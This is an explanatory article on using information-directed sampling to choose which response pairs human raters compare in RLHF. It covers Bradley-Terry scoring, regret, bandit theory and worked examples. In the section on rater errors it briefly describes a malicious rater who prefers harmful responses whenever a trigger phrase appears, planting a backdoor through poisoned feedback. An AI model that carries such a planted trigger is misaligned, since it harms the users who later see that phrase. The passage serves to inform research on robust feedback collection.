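# Information-directed sampling for choosing which responses human raters compare

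## What does choosing comparisons for human raters involve?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' own output. Usually, a rater reads a prompt and two responses and picks the better response. Helpfulness and good style are hard to define with a formula, but people can recognise them fairly reliably when comparing two examples. Each comparison costs money, and developers learn much more from some comparisons than from others. Information-directed sampling, which comes from the study of repeated decisions under uncertainty, is one rule for choosing among them. It weighs the expected loss from an action against what the action would reveal about the best option.

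### The training loop

RLHF starts from a model that can already follow instructions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the remaining work into collecting preferences, fitting a model of them, and training the language model to score well under that model.

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the loop built at Google DeepMind. For each prompt in a batch of 64, the algorithm samples sixteen responses from the current language model and sends two of them to a rater. The prompt and its two responses are called a query, and the rater's answer is called a label. A reward model, which gives each response a single numerical score, then takes a small training step that raises the score of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Before the next batch, the language model also takes a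 training step that makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for straying too far from an average of its recent versions.

The reward model is needed because training the language model takes far more judgements than raters can supply. In each cycle, the DeepMind algorithm trains the language model on 64 more prompts using only the reward model's scores.

Other developers run the steps once. They gather every label on responses from one fixed model, fit the reward model, and then train the language model. Commercial practice often lies in between. Lambert describes a typical contract in which a vendor delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks, and the developer tries to improve the model as each batch arrives.

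### From choices to scores

A label records only which response won. To turn wins into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. If response A has score a and response B has score b, the probability that a rater picks A is

P(A over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + eᵇ⁻ᵃ)

The log odds of choosing A equal a − b. If the scores differ by 1, the rater picks the better response with probability 2.718 / 3.718, or 73% of the time. A difference of 2 gives 88%, a difference of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%. Adding ten to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

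Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The penalty for each label is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice. If the two responses' scores differ by 1, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picks the higher-scoring response and 1.31 when the rater picks the other, so a surprising label moves the scores more.

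Agreement rates give a rough estimate of how far apart typical responses are on this scale. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cite rates of 63% to 77%, some between pairs of raters and some between raters and researchers. If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly and every pair of responses had the same score difference, those rates would imply a difference of roughly 1.1 to 1.9.

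That calculation assumes the model is correct, which agreement rates cannot confirm. Two groups of raters with firm, opposite preferences could produce the same rates without any randomness. Casper and colleagues cite research that found distinct clusters of human feedback, and they object that current techniques treat such disagreement as noise, so the majority wins.

### What labels cost, and what a developer can choose

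Lambert estimates that one human preference in 2026 costs about a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars, while a judgement by an AI model costs less than a cent. A smaller contract costs about $500,000, which at those prices buys between 50,000 and 500,000 labels. Developers have to discard some of these because of quality problems, especially in the early batches. Expert labels cost even more. Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023), in *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, name safety, health and scientific problems as areas where the cost can be substantial.

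Labels also become less useful as the model changes. According to Lambert, preference data works best when the responses come from the model in training or a closely related one, so comparisons between an older model's answers can only partly replace new ones. Every project therefore has a labelling budget, a fixed number of labels that it can buy.

Within that budget several things are open to choice:

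- **The prompt.** Mehta and colleagues let their algorithm pick the prompts on which it is most uncertain how good the best available response is. Asghari and colleagues take prompts in random order and leave their selection to future work.
- **The pair.** Sixteen sampled responses make 120 possible pairs. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, sampled 100 responses per prompt, which makes 4,950.
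- **The rater.** A developer can send a medical question to a physician, or a disputed item to someone with a good record.
- **Whether to ask at all.** Lambert cites work that routes the hard items to people and leaves most of the rest to AI judges.

The pair is the cheapest of these to experiment with, since extra candidate responses cost only computation.

### Uncertainty in bits

Choosing a query well requires some account of what the learner (the algorithm that fits the scores) does not yet know. The posterior is the learner's set of probabilities over possible scores after the labels so far. Entropy measures how spread out those probabilities are. For two possibilities with probabilities p and 1 − p it is

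h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

which equals 1 bit at even odds and 0 when the matter is certain. The information gain of a query is the expected drop in entropy, about some stated target, from one more label.

Suppose a bag holds two trick coins, one with heads on both sides and one with tails on both, and someone draws one without looking. One toss shows which coin it is, so entropy falls from 1 bit to 0, an information gain of 1 bit. If the coin is instead an ordinary one that everybody knows to be fair, the forecast for the toss is still 50/50, but the result reveals nothing about the coin and the information gain is zero.

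Raters usually fall between these extremes. Suppose the scores of two responses differ by 1, and the learner knows the size of the difference but thinks either response is equally likely to be better. Entropy starts at 1 bit. After one label, the learner is 73% confident that the response the rater picked is better. This lowers the entropy to 0.84 bits, so the label provides 0.16 bits of information. Each further label shifts the log odds by 1 toward the response the rater picks, and reaching 95% confidence takes about six labels on average. At Lambert's prices, six labels for one pair cost six to sixty dollars.

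Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, made this quantity much easier to compute by working from the rater's answer instead of the scores. They took the entropy of the answer and subtracted the entropy that would remain if the true scores were known. In the example, that is 1 − 0.84, the same 0.16 bits. This avoids most of the arithmetic because an answer has only two possible values, while a reward model has a great many parameters. By this measure, a good query is one whose answer the learner is unsure of because different plausible sets of scores give confident but conflicting predictions.

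Uncertainty about which trick coin came out of the bag is epistemic, or reducible, because more data removes it. The randomness of a fair coin is aleatoric, or irreducible, uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds in both cases, but a dictionary would resolve only the uncertainty about the word.

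An ordinary reward model gives one score per response, so a 50% prediction may mean either that raters are evenly split or that the model has too little data to predict their choice. In *Epistemic Neural Networks*, Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021) propose a test using a drawing that people might label a rabbit or a duck. If one person's label would change the forecast for the next person's, then at least part of the uncertainty is reducible. To apply this idea at the scale of a language model, Asghari and colleagues attach 100 small networks to the reward model and use the spread of their predictions to approximate a posterior that nobody could compute exactly.

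### Regret

Information gain depends on the quantity being estimated, and a label can be informative about something that does not matter. Dwaracherla and colleagues warn that a learner designed only to reduce uncertainty about scores may use labels to refine its estimate for a response that earlier labels have already shown to be poor. Choosing comparisons therefore requires a measure of success in addition to information gain.

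The usual measure of performance is regret, which is how far the chosen options fall short of the best option, added up over all rounds. Suppose three responses have true scores of 2, 1 and 0, and a learner shows one response per round. If it shows the worst response twice, the middle one three times and the best one five times, its regret is 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7.

Simple regret depends only on the final choice, made after the ten rounds in the budget are used up. If the learner then recommends the response with score 2, its simple regret is zero. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) defines simple regret as the average reward of the best option minus the expected average reward of the final choice, and concludes that the two kinds of regret call for different algorithms.

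Regret is harder to define when each round shows two responses. The Stanford course *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* distinguishes strong regret, which measures how far the worse response shown falls short of the best available, from weak regret, which measures the same gap for the better one. Showing the responses with scores 2 and 1 together incurs strong regret but no weak regret. Neither measure obviously fits a paid rater, who loses little by reading a bad answer, whereas a member of the public who came to a chatbot for help may lose a good deal.

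### How raters go wrong

Noise is rater error that is independent across labels, so it averages out. For example, a tired rater misreads a date and picks the worse answer, but the next rater does not make the same mistake. If each rater picks the better response 73% of the time, a majority of 25 raters will be right more than 99% of the time.

Shared bias pushes many labels the same way. Lambert lists a preference for longer text among the common biases in this kind of data, along with flattery and formatting habits. Suppose every rater mistakes padding for thoroughness, which adds 2 to a padded answer's apparent score. A concise answer whose true score is 1 higher then looks 1 worse. Raters pick the padded answer 73% of the time, and the majority among 25 of them is wrong more than 99% of the time. The learner's posterior narrows just as fast as it did with unbiased noise, but around the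 wrong response.

An adversarial label comes from someone who wants the learner to reach a wrong conclusion. Unlike a biased rater, an adversary can choose which labels to corrupt. Casper and colleagues describe a malicious rater who prefers the harmful response whenever a particular trigger phrase appears, so that the trained model misbehaves when it sees that phrase. Such a rater could answer honestly everywhere else and look reliable on average. In 2023 they thought it unclear how feasible this attack was in RLHF, though similar attacks on instruction training had worked with very few examples.

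The Bradley-Terry model treats all rater error as random noise. This affects how to interpret the experiments as well as the theory, because both DeepMind teams replaced human raters with a simulator, a larger reward model whose scores they put through the Bradley-Terry formula to draw each label. The simulator's scores served as the truth, so the experiments included no shared rater bias and no adversary.

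### The baseline

Most RLHF systems pick the responses to compare at random. They sample one response to the prompt from the language model, sample again until they get a different one, and send both to a rater. Dwaracherla and colleagues call this passive exploration, and it is the baseline that more deliberate methods have to outperform.

An example from Asghari and colleagues shows the weakness of choosing pairs at random. The prompt asks whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative in sentiment. The sixteen sampled responses include "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and a rater who has to choose between those two would do so almost at random. Another available pair is "positive" and "Neutral.", where the rater's choice is informative. A random draw may select either pair, and the label costs the same for both.

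Still, passive selection needs no posterior, so a bad estimate of uncertainty cannot distort its choices, and its responses improve as the language model does, provided that the developer keeps sampling from the latest version. Asghari and colleagues ran an offline baseline that draws every pair from the initial model, and an online baseline that picks two at random from sixteen responses generated by the most recently updated model. A method that outperforms the offline baseline may owe much of its advantage to responses from a newer model. Comparing it with the online baseline comes much closer to isolating the value of choosing the pair.

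## How does information-directed sampling choose an action?

Information-directed sampling (IDS) is a rule for choosing actions in bandit problems, where a learner repeatedly picks one action from a fixed list and sees its reward. Trying an unfamiliar action may lower the reward now but raise it later, once the learner knows more. Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, proposed weighing these two effects with a single ratio. Their basic setting is easier than one in which raters compare responses, because the learner sees the reward itself.

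### The information ratio

The learner starts with a prior, which is its set of probabilities over possible rewards before any data, and updates it to a posterior after every round. From the posterior it computes two numbers for each action a:

- **Δ(a), the expected regret.** This is the expected reward of the best action, whichever that turns out to be, minus the expected reward of a.
- **g(a), the information gain.** The target here is which action is best.

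The learner may also pick at random among several actions. For a mix π, the expected regret Δ(π) and the information gain g(π) are averages over its actions, weighted by the probability of picking each one. The information ratio of the mix is

Ψ(π) = Δ(π)² / g(π)

In each round, IDS finds the probability distribution over actions with the smallest ratio of squared expected regret to expected information gain, measured in bits, about which action is best. It draws an action from that distribution and uses the result to update its posterior. Once no action can provide more information about which is best, IDS plays the one with the lowest expected regret.

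Russo and Van Roy give an example of how a broader target can be wasteful. Suppose a shop can show a customer any selection of products, and the customer picks a favourite and rates it. Showing everything is the best action whatever the customer's tastes. A rule that values information about the customer's whole ranking may show everything once, then hide the favourite to discover the second favourite, then hide that too, and get a worse rating each time. IDS keeps showing everything, because learning the rest of the ranking wouldn't change the best action.

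### Actions that Thompson sampling never takes

Thompson sampling draws one set of rewards from the posterior and plays the action that would be best if that set were true. An upper-confidence rule plays the action with the highest average reward still consistent with the data. Both rules concentrate on actions that might be best, which is often sensible, but neither will take an action that cannot be best, even if it would reveal a great deal.

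One of Russo and Van Roy's examples makes this vivid. Suppose there are eight doors, and the same one pays 1 in every round while the others pay nothing. A ninth action pays 1/(2θ), where θ is the number of the winning door, so a payment of 1/6 means that door 3 is the winner. The ninth action never pays more than 1/2, so it is never the best action. In the first round the figures are:

| First action | Expected regret | Information gain | Information ratio |
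|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | 0.875 | 0.54 bits | 1.41 |
| Take the ninth action | 0.83 | 3 bits | 0.23 |

Thompson sampling and upper-confidence rules open doors one at a time, opening 3.5 wrong doors on average. IDS takes the ninth action, learns which door is right, and has no regret after that. With 1,000 doors, the other rules open about 500 wrong doors on average, while IDS's total regret is still less than 1.

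Russo and Van Roy call this example somewhat contrived and offer another of more practical interest, the simplest case of a sparse linear problem. Exactly one of 1,024 ingredients is active. Each test mixes any number of ingredients in equal parts, and the reward is the fraction of the mixture that is active. The best action is to use the active ingredient alone, so Thompson sampling and upper-confidence rules test only single ingredients, and they fail about 512 times on average before they find the active one.

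IDS tests a mixture of half the remaining candidates. A mixture of 512 has an even chance of containing the active ingredient, and its reward is 1/512 if it does, so its expected reward is 1/1,024, the same as for a pure ingredient. But testing the mixture provides 1 bit of information, compared with 0.011 bits for a pure ingredient. Ten tests are enough to find the active ingredient, with a total regret of about 9. If rewards were noisy, which they are not in this example, a reward of 1/512 would be hard to tell from zero and halving would lose much of its advantage.

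### Why the rule mixes actions

In both examples, a single action has the smallest ratio. In other problems, the learner has to randomise. Suppose one coin gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and a second coin does so with probability either 3/4 or 1/4. The learner believes there is a 20% chance that the second coin's probability is 3/4.

A fixed rule assigns one coin to each possible belief. If it assigns the fair coin to the current belief, the learner discovers nothing, so its belief stays the same and it plays the fair coin forever. If the rule assigns the unknown coin to every belief, the learner keeps playing that coin even when it is bad. Either way, expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds for some starting beliefs.

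IDS avoids both traps by mixing:

| Choice | Expected regret | Information gain | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the fair coin | 0.05 | 0 bits | infinite |
| Always the unknown coin | 0.20 | 0.123 bits | 0.33 |
| The unknown coin one time in three | 0.10 | 0.041 bits | 0.24 |

If q is the probability of playing the unknown coin, the ratio is (0.05 + 0.15q)² / (0.123q), which is smallest at q = 1/3. As the learner's expected payoff from the unknown coin falls, q shrinks but never reaches zero.

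Mixing helps here only because the expected regret is squared. Without the square, the ratio would be (0.05 + 0.15q) / (0.123q), which keeps falling until q = 1. Some single action always minimises an unsquared ratio of two averages, so a rule based on one would never need to mix. In this example, it would play the unknown coin however many times that coin had lost.

Squaring regret also puts it on the same scale as information. Suppose the unknown coin's chance of paying is equally likely to be slightly above or slightly below 1/2. Halving its distance from 1/2 halves the expected regret of playing it, but cuts the information from a toss to about a quarter. As the distance shrinks, squared regret divided by information therefore stays roughly constant, while plain regret divided by information grows without limit. Other exponents are possible. *Mirror Descent and the Information Ratio*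 (2020) covers exponents of 2 and above, and *Sparse Optimistic Information Directed Sampling* (2025) uses cubed regret for sparse linear problems.

### Why two actions are enough

Russo and Van Roy prove that some mix of at most two actions always attains the smallest ratio, so the search can skip mixes of more than two. To see why, we can plot each action as a point, with its expected regret on the horizontal axis and its information gain on the vertical axis. A mix is then a weighted average of points.

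At the best mix, moving a little probability from one of its actions to another cannot lower the ratio. Setting the derivatives equal shows that every action i in the mix satisfies

g(i) = c + (2Δ\*/Ψ\*) Δ(i)

where Δ\* and Ψ\* are the regret and the ratio of the best mix and c is a constant. This is the equation of a straight line, so all the actions in the mix lie on it. Any average of points on a line falls somewhere between the two end points, and a suitable mix of those two reaches the same place. It has the same regret, the same information gain and hence the same ratio.

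A program can therefore go through every pair of actions, find the best split for each, and keep the pair with the smallest ratio. *Information-Directed Sampling for Causal Bandits* (2026) repeats this search for each context in which the learner has to act.

### The regret bound

Suppose the information ratio never exceeds some number λ. Let H be the entropy of the learner's initial probabilities about which action is best, and T the number of rounds. Then

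expected total regret ≤ √(λ × H × T)

The proof has four steps:

1. By the definition of the ratio, the regret in round t is √(Ψₜ gₜ), which is at most √λ × √gₜ.
2. Adding up the rounds, total regret is at most √λ × (√g₁ + … + √g_T).
3. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality says that the sum of T square roots is at most the square root of T times the sum of the numbers under the roots. For 1 and 9, for instance, 1 + 3 = 4, which is less than √(2 × 10) = 4.47. Total regret is therefore at most √(λ × T × (g₁ + … + g_T)).
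4. By the chain rule for mutual information, the gains from successive observations add up to the information in all of them together. Each gain is an expected drop in entropy, so the sum is the initial entropy minus the expected final entropy. Entropy cannot fall below zero, so the sum is at most H.

The gains depend on random data, so the full proof takes expectations, but the steps are the same. Quadrupling the number of rounds only doubles the regret bound, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. A learner that starts with a good idea of which action is best has a smaller H and a tighter bound.

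The value of λ depends on how much one action reveals about the others. Russo and Van Roy give these bounds for rewards that span a range of at most 1, with information in natural units (one bit is 0.693 of these):

- **Unrelated actions:** λ is half the number of actions.
- **Linear rewards:** λ is d/2, where d is the number of features that determine an action's reward. Thirty actions with five features have a λ of 2.5 instead of 15.
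- **Full information:** λ is 1/2, however many actions there are, because every observation shows what each action would have paid.

All three come from Russo and Van Roy's earlier paper, *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling* (2014). By construction, IDS has the smallest ratio of any rule, so any upper limit on Thompson sampling's ratio also applies to IDS.

To bound the regret of Thompson sampling when actions are unrelated, let p(a) be the probability that a is best, r(a) its expected reward, and r(a|b) its expected reward if b is best. The expected regret is the sum over actions of p(a) × [r(a|a) − r(a)]. The information gain is at least twice the sum, over all pairs of a and b, of p(a) × p(b) × [r(a|b) − r(a)]². Keeping only the terms where a = b and applying Cauchy-Schwarz shows that the squared regret is at most half the number of actions times the information gain.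 The regret can therefore be large only when learning which action is best would greatly change the learner's forecasts, and in that case the rewards it observes must be informative.

The two methods have the same bound, so it cannot show that IDS is better than Thompson sampling. The bound can also be loose. For ten unrelated actions, a uniform prior and 1,000 rounds, it is √(5 × 2.30 × 1,000), or about 107. In Russo and Van Roy's simulations of such a problem with win-or-lose rewards, IDS had an average regret of 18.0 and Thompson sampling 28.1. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (2021) gives a case where the information ratio is infinite, so the bound puts no limit on regret.

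### The cost of computing it

IDS needs far more computation than competing methods. With 70 unrelated actions, Russo and Van Roy's program took 0.19 seconds to choose one, against 0.00003 seconds for Thompson sampling. That delay is serious for a busy website but hardly matters when each observation is a paid human label. The bigger difficulty is that Russo and Van Roy worked with problems in which a computer can easily calculate the posterior or sample from it, and neither is easy with a large neural network.

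Much of the remaining computation goes into the information gain. Russo and Van Roy replace it with a variance, v(a), which is easier to compute and measures how much the expected reward of a depends on which action is best. For rewards between 0 and 1, the information gain in natural units is at least 2v(a), so a high variance guarantees a high information gain. Variance-based IDS minimises Δ(π)² / v(π), and the bounds for unrelated actions and linear rewards still hold.

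The calculation is easy when rewards are linear. The program draws 10,000 sets of parameters from the posterior, groups the sets by which action is best under each, and averages the parameters within each group. An action's variance is the spread of its predicted reward across these group averages, weighted by group size. With 100 actions and 30 features, a decision took 0.08 seconds.

Russo and Van Roy compared average regret over 2,000 runs. Bayes UCB is an upper-confidence rule that takes its limits from the posterior.

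| Problem | Variance-based IDS | Thompson sampling | Bayes UCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated actions, win-or-lose rewards | 18.1 | 28.1 | 22.8 |
| Ten unrelated actions, normally distributed rewards | 58.4 | 69.1 | 63.8 |
| Thirty actions, linear rewards with five features | 29.2 | 38.0 | 32.9 |

These averages favour IDS, but another upper-confidence rule did slightly better on the last two problems (53.8 and 29.1) after Russo and Van Roy tuned it to each one. IDS also had worse bad runs. With normally distributed rewards, one run in twenty had regret above 158 under IDS, compared with 127 under Thompson sampling.

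The variance-based substitute can also miss the kind of information that motivated IDS. In the eight-door example, the ninth action identifies the winner, but its payments are mostly small and close together, so its variance is only 0.019, compared with 0.109 for opening a door. The variance-based ratio is 36.5 for the ninth action and 7.0 for a door, so the substitute starts by guessing a door.

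### Confidence sets in place of a prior

A developer may not have a reliable prior. *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise* (Kirschner and Krause, 2018) replaces the prior with confidence intervals, which contain the true average rewards with a chosen probability, such as 99%. It defines an action's regret pessimistically, as the highest upper limit of any action minus that action's own lower limit. If the interval for average reward is 0.5 to 0.7 for action A and 0.3 to 0.9 for action B, the highest upper limit is 0.9, so A has a regret of 0.4 and B a regret of 0.6.

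The main measure of information in this version is log(1 + σ²/ρ²), where σ is the uncertainty about the action's average reward and ρ is the size of the noise. IDS minimises squared regret divided by information, as before. The guarantee holds with high probability for any true reward function in the assumed class, so it doesn't depend on a prior. For linear rewards with d features, regret over T rounds grows no faster than d√T, apart from logarithmic factors.

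Kirschner and Krause wanted a rule for cases where noise varies between actions. Suppose every action has a twin with the same average reward but much noisier observations. Thompson sampling and standard upper-confidence rules do not distinguish between the twins, whereas IDS tends to choose the less noisy one. In simulations with 30 actions, some versions of IDS outperformed both alternatives when noise varied. When noise was constant, the version that measured information about the whole reward function explored too much, for the same reason as in the shop example.

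### Looking one step ahead

IDS considers only what the next observation will reveal. A perfect planner would consider every possible sequence of future observations, which is almost always too much to compute. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) describes a problem where looking only one step ahead matters. Two samples of one particular action identify the best action with certainty, but the first sample alone reveals nothing, so a rule that maximises one-step information gain never takes it. IDS uses the same measure of information, so it would not choose this action either unless the action's regret were very low.

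Even so, IDS is less short-sighted than rules that value an observation only by how much it improves the next decision. The knowledge gradient, a well-known rule of that kind, fails on the two coins. One win raises the chance that the unknown coin is good from 20% to 43%, which still leaves its expected reward below that of the fair coin. Since no single toss can change the decision, the knowledge gradient assigns no value to tossing the unknown coin and plays the fair coin forever, for an expected loss of 50 over 1,000 rounds. IDS does assign value to the toss, because the shift from 20% to 43% is information about which coin is better.

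Hirling, Nicoletti and Celani (2025), in *Information-directed sampling for bandits*, measured how much performance IDS loses by looking only one step ahead. They used two-coin problems small enough for a computer to find the best policy. When tossing either coin was equally informative, IDS was optimal. When one coin was fair, IDS gave up on the unknown coin too soon. A version with unsquared regret came closer to the optimum in most of the problems they tried, although it sometimes explored too much. This version could omit the square because they had also changed the information measure so that even the fair coin scored above zero.

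*Amortized Thompson Sampling and Efficient Information-Directed Sampling for Simulator-Based Design* (2026) compares IDS with pure information gain and one-step lookahead. In the step where each rule chose the action, average regret was 0.65 for IDS, 1.19 for pure information gain and 1.09 for one-step lookahead. By the final step, IDS had slightly higher regret, at 0.05 compared with 0.03 for each of the others.

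The strongest reply to the objection concerns long runs. *Asymptotically Optimal Information-Directed Sampling* (Kirschner, Lattimore and colleagues, 2020) studies linear problems, including one with three actions and two unknown numbers, x and y. The average reward is x for action A, 0.99x + 0.02y for action B, and y for action C, and all three rewards are equally noisy. The true values are x = 1 and y = 0, so A is best, with an average reward of 1, and B is close behind at 0.99.

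Thompson sampling and upper-confidence rules soon rule out C as the best action and stop playing it. They still have to check that B isn't better than A, which depends on y. They can then learn about y only by playing B, where y has a weight of 0.02, so it takes 2,500 plays of B to learn as much about y as one play of C. At 0.01 each, those plays add up to a regret of 25, compared with 1 for a single play of C.

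For any such problem, there is a lowest possible rate at which regret can grow in the long run. This rate is set by the allocation of plays that rules out every alternative to the best action with the least regret. Kirschner and colleagues prove that their version of IDS achieves this rate, which Thompson sampling and upper-confidence rules do not. Its measure of information gives the most weight to the alternatives that are hardest to rule out, and these weights change as evidence comes in. A long series of one-step choices therefore approaches the least-regret allocation. The search also takes less computation, because IDS only needs to mix the apparent best action with one other, so the work grows with the number of actions rather than its square.

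The theorem assumes that there is a single best action and that its features are not all zero. It also describes long-run behavior. The terms that become negligible over time can depend exponentially on how close the best two actions are, so when those two are close, the result may not be informative until after a very large number of rounds. For shorter runs, Kirschner and colleagues prove a separate bound that grows as d√T, again apart from a logarithmic factor.

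### What the guarantee assumes

Russo and Van Roy's bound is an average over problems drawn from the learner's prior, so it assumes that the prior is correct. If the prior rules out the truth, the learner cannot recover it from any amount of data. The bound also assumes that the learner correctly models how observations arise. Given the true parameters, outcomes must be independent across rounds and follow the distribution that the learner uses to update its posterior. The learner must also know how much reward each outcome is worth.

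The proof relies on these assumptions to equate the learner's calculations with what happens on average. If the model is wrong, the calculated regret may differ from the real regret, and entropy may fall because the learner is becoming sure of something false.

The two-coin example shows how much a learner can lose when its model is wrong. Suppose the unknown coin is the bad kind, but a faulty counter records half of its losses as wins. The learner then sees it win 62.5% of the time. Under the learner's model, each win multiplies the odds that the coin is good by three, and each loss divides them by three. The counter records more wins than losses, so the learner becomes certain that the coin is good and always plays it. From then on, the learner loses 0.25 per round, or 250 every 1,000 rounds. With a correct model, the bound on its loss over the first 1,000 rounds is 22.

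Replacing the prior with confidence sets wouldn't solve this problem, because Kirschner and Krause assume that errors average out to zero and that the learner knows a limit on their size. *Bandit Convex Optimisation* (2024) uses the information ratio to bound regret even when an adversary sets the losses, but the learner still observes the true loss of each action it takes. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) describes a form of IDS in which language models estimate the regret and information gain of each action. This avoids computing a posterior, but the regret bound for IDS applies only if the estimates match the values that a correct posterior would give.

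## How does the rule work when the action is a pair of responses?

When the learner chooses a pair of responses instead of a single one, it receives only the rater's choice between them, not a score. Both responses count towards regret, so showing the best response next to a poor one still adds regret.

### What the learner sees and what it pays for

Researchers call this problem a dueling bandit. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* defines regret as the sum of how far each of the two options falls short of the best one. *Utility-based Dueling Bandits as a Partial Monitoring Game* (2015) instead defines the learner's reward as the average value of the two. Averaging halves every regret and divides every information ratio by four, so IDS picks the same pair either way. *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) makes a bigger change by counting only the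 regret of the first response in each pair. The second response then adds no regret, so a learner can choose it purely for what the comparison will reveal.

When regret counts both responses, the pair with the lowest expected regret is always the response that currently looks best, shown twice. Comparing a response with itself provides no information, so a learner that keeps choosing this pair can never discover that it was wrong about which response is best. In most bandit problems, a learner that keeps playing the apparent best option at least collects more data about it.

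Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2020), in *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring*, study the wider class of problems in which a learner doesn't observe the rewards it earns. They prove that with finitely many actions and linear rewards, the lowest achievable worst-case regret over T rounds is zero or grows as √T, T^(2/3) or T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Duels in which the learner can compare any two options belong to the √T group, like ordinary bandits. If the learner can compare only neighbouring options in some fixed arrangement, regret may grow as T^(2/3), because the learner may have to use options it already knows to be poor. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000 and T^(2/3) is 10,000, before constants. A rater can compare any two responses to the same prompt, so the √T rate is achievable.

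### An example with four responses

Suppose a prompt has four candidate responses, A, B, C and D. The learner knows that one of A and B has a score of 2 and the other has a score of 1, but not which is which. It also knows that one of C and D has a score of 0 and the other has a score of −3, again in unknown order. All four combinations are equally likely.

Comparing A with B has a regret of 1, because one of them is the best response and the other scores 1 lower. A label provides 0.160 bits about which is better, as in the earlier example of two responses whose scores differ by 1, so the information ratio is 1² / 0.160, or about 6.2.

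Comparing A with C is much worse. A falls short of the best response by 0.5 on average and C by 3.5, so the regret is 4. If A is the best response, the rater picks it over C 88% or 99% of the time, depending on C's score, for an average of 94%. If A is second best, it wins 73% or 98% of the time, for an average of 86%. The rater will probably pick A in either case, so the answer provides only 0.013 bits about which response is best. By symmetry, the same figures apply to A with D, B with C and B with D.

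Comparing C with D has a regret of 2 + 5 = 7 and provides no information about the best response, which is certain to be A or B.

| Pair | Expected regret | Information about the best response | Information ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.160 bits | 6.2 |
| A and C | 4 | 0.013 bits | 1,240 |
| C and D | 7 | 0 bits | infinite |

IDS starts by comparing A with B. Suppose the first two raters both pick A. The learner is now 88% confident that A is best, so showing A twice has an expected regret of 0.24, while comparing A with B still has a regret of 1. IDS now minimizes the ratio by comparing A with B 31% of the time and showing A twice otherwise. In a labelling project, the developer would buy no label in a round that shows A twice.

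### Information about what?

The ranking of pairs changes completely if the learner wants to know every score. The scores have four possible combinations, or 2 bits of uncertainty. A label for C and D removes the most uncertainty, 0.725 bits, because the rater picks the better of the two 95% of the time, but it gives no information about which response is best. A label for A and B removes only 0.160 bits.

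IDS has some protection against choosing the wrong target, because regret is in the numerator of the ratio. If we put information about the scores in the denominator, the ratios are 6.2 for A and B, 177 for A and C, and 68 for C and D, so the rule still picks A and B. But a learner that ignores regret and maximises information about the scores would start with C and D.

In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) found that existing optimistic methods, such as upper-confidence rules, also tend to choose pairs that fail to reduce the uncertainty about score differences that is most useful to resolve. They prove that the regret of such methods can grow in proportion to the number of rounds for an exponentially long time. Their method directs its queries at the score differences that matter most for improving the language model.

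### Variance as a substitute for information

A simpler rule is to choose the pair for which predictions of the rater's answer vary most across plausible sets of scores. According to *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025), the first RLHF systems did this by training several reward models and asking people about the pairs on which the models' predictions differed most. Asghari and colleagues apply a similar variance rule to a language model.

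Pinsker's inequality, a standard result about how far apart two probability distributions are, links this variance to information. Let p be the probability that the rater picks the first response under one particular set of scores, and let m be the average of p over the posterior. The steps are:

1. The information that the answer provides about the scores is the average, over the posterior, of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between a choice with probability p and a choice with probability m. This divergence measures how surprising the answers would be to someone who expected m when the truth was p.
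2. For a choice between two responses, Pinsker's inequality says that the divergence, in natural units (nats), is at least 2(p − m)².
3. The average of (p − m)² over the posterior is the variance of p. The information about the scores is therefore at least twice the variance.

In the example, p for A and B is either 0.731 or 0.269, so its variance is 0.231², or 0.053. For C and D, p is either 0.953 or 0.047, so its variance is 0.205.

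| Pair | Variance of the choice probability | Twice the variance | Information about the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.053 | 0.107 | 0.111 nats |
| A and C | 0.011 | 0.022 | 0.063 nats |
| C and D | 0.205 | 0.410 | 0.502 nats |

The bound is close for A and B but loose for A and C, where the information is nearly three times the bound. A high variance guarantees a lot of information about the scores, but a lower variance doesn't always mean less information. The information is also at most the variance divided by m(1 − m), so a pair with no variance provides none.

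A rule that maximises this variance would choose C and D, even though comparing them gives no information about the best response. The remedy, as in Russo and Van Roy's variance-based IDS, is to average the choice probability over all the sets of scores that share a best response, then take the variance of those averages. For A and B, this variance is still 0.053. For C and D, the average is 0.5 whichever response is best, so the variance is zero. The information about the best response is at least twice the variance of the averages, again by Pinsker's inequality.

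### Kirschner and Krause's pairwise algorithm

*Bias-Robust Bayesian Optimization via Dueling Bandits* (Kirschner and Krause, 2021) presents a fast IDS algorithm for choosing pairs. Kirschner and Krause designed it for measurements with a hidden bias, but it works for duels in general. Like their earlier version of IDS, it uses confidence limits instead of a prior over scores.

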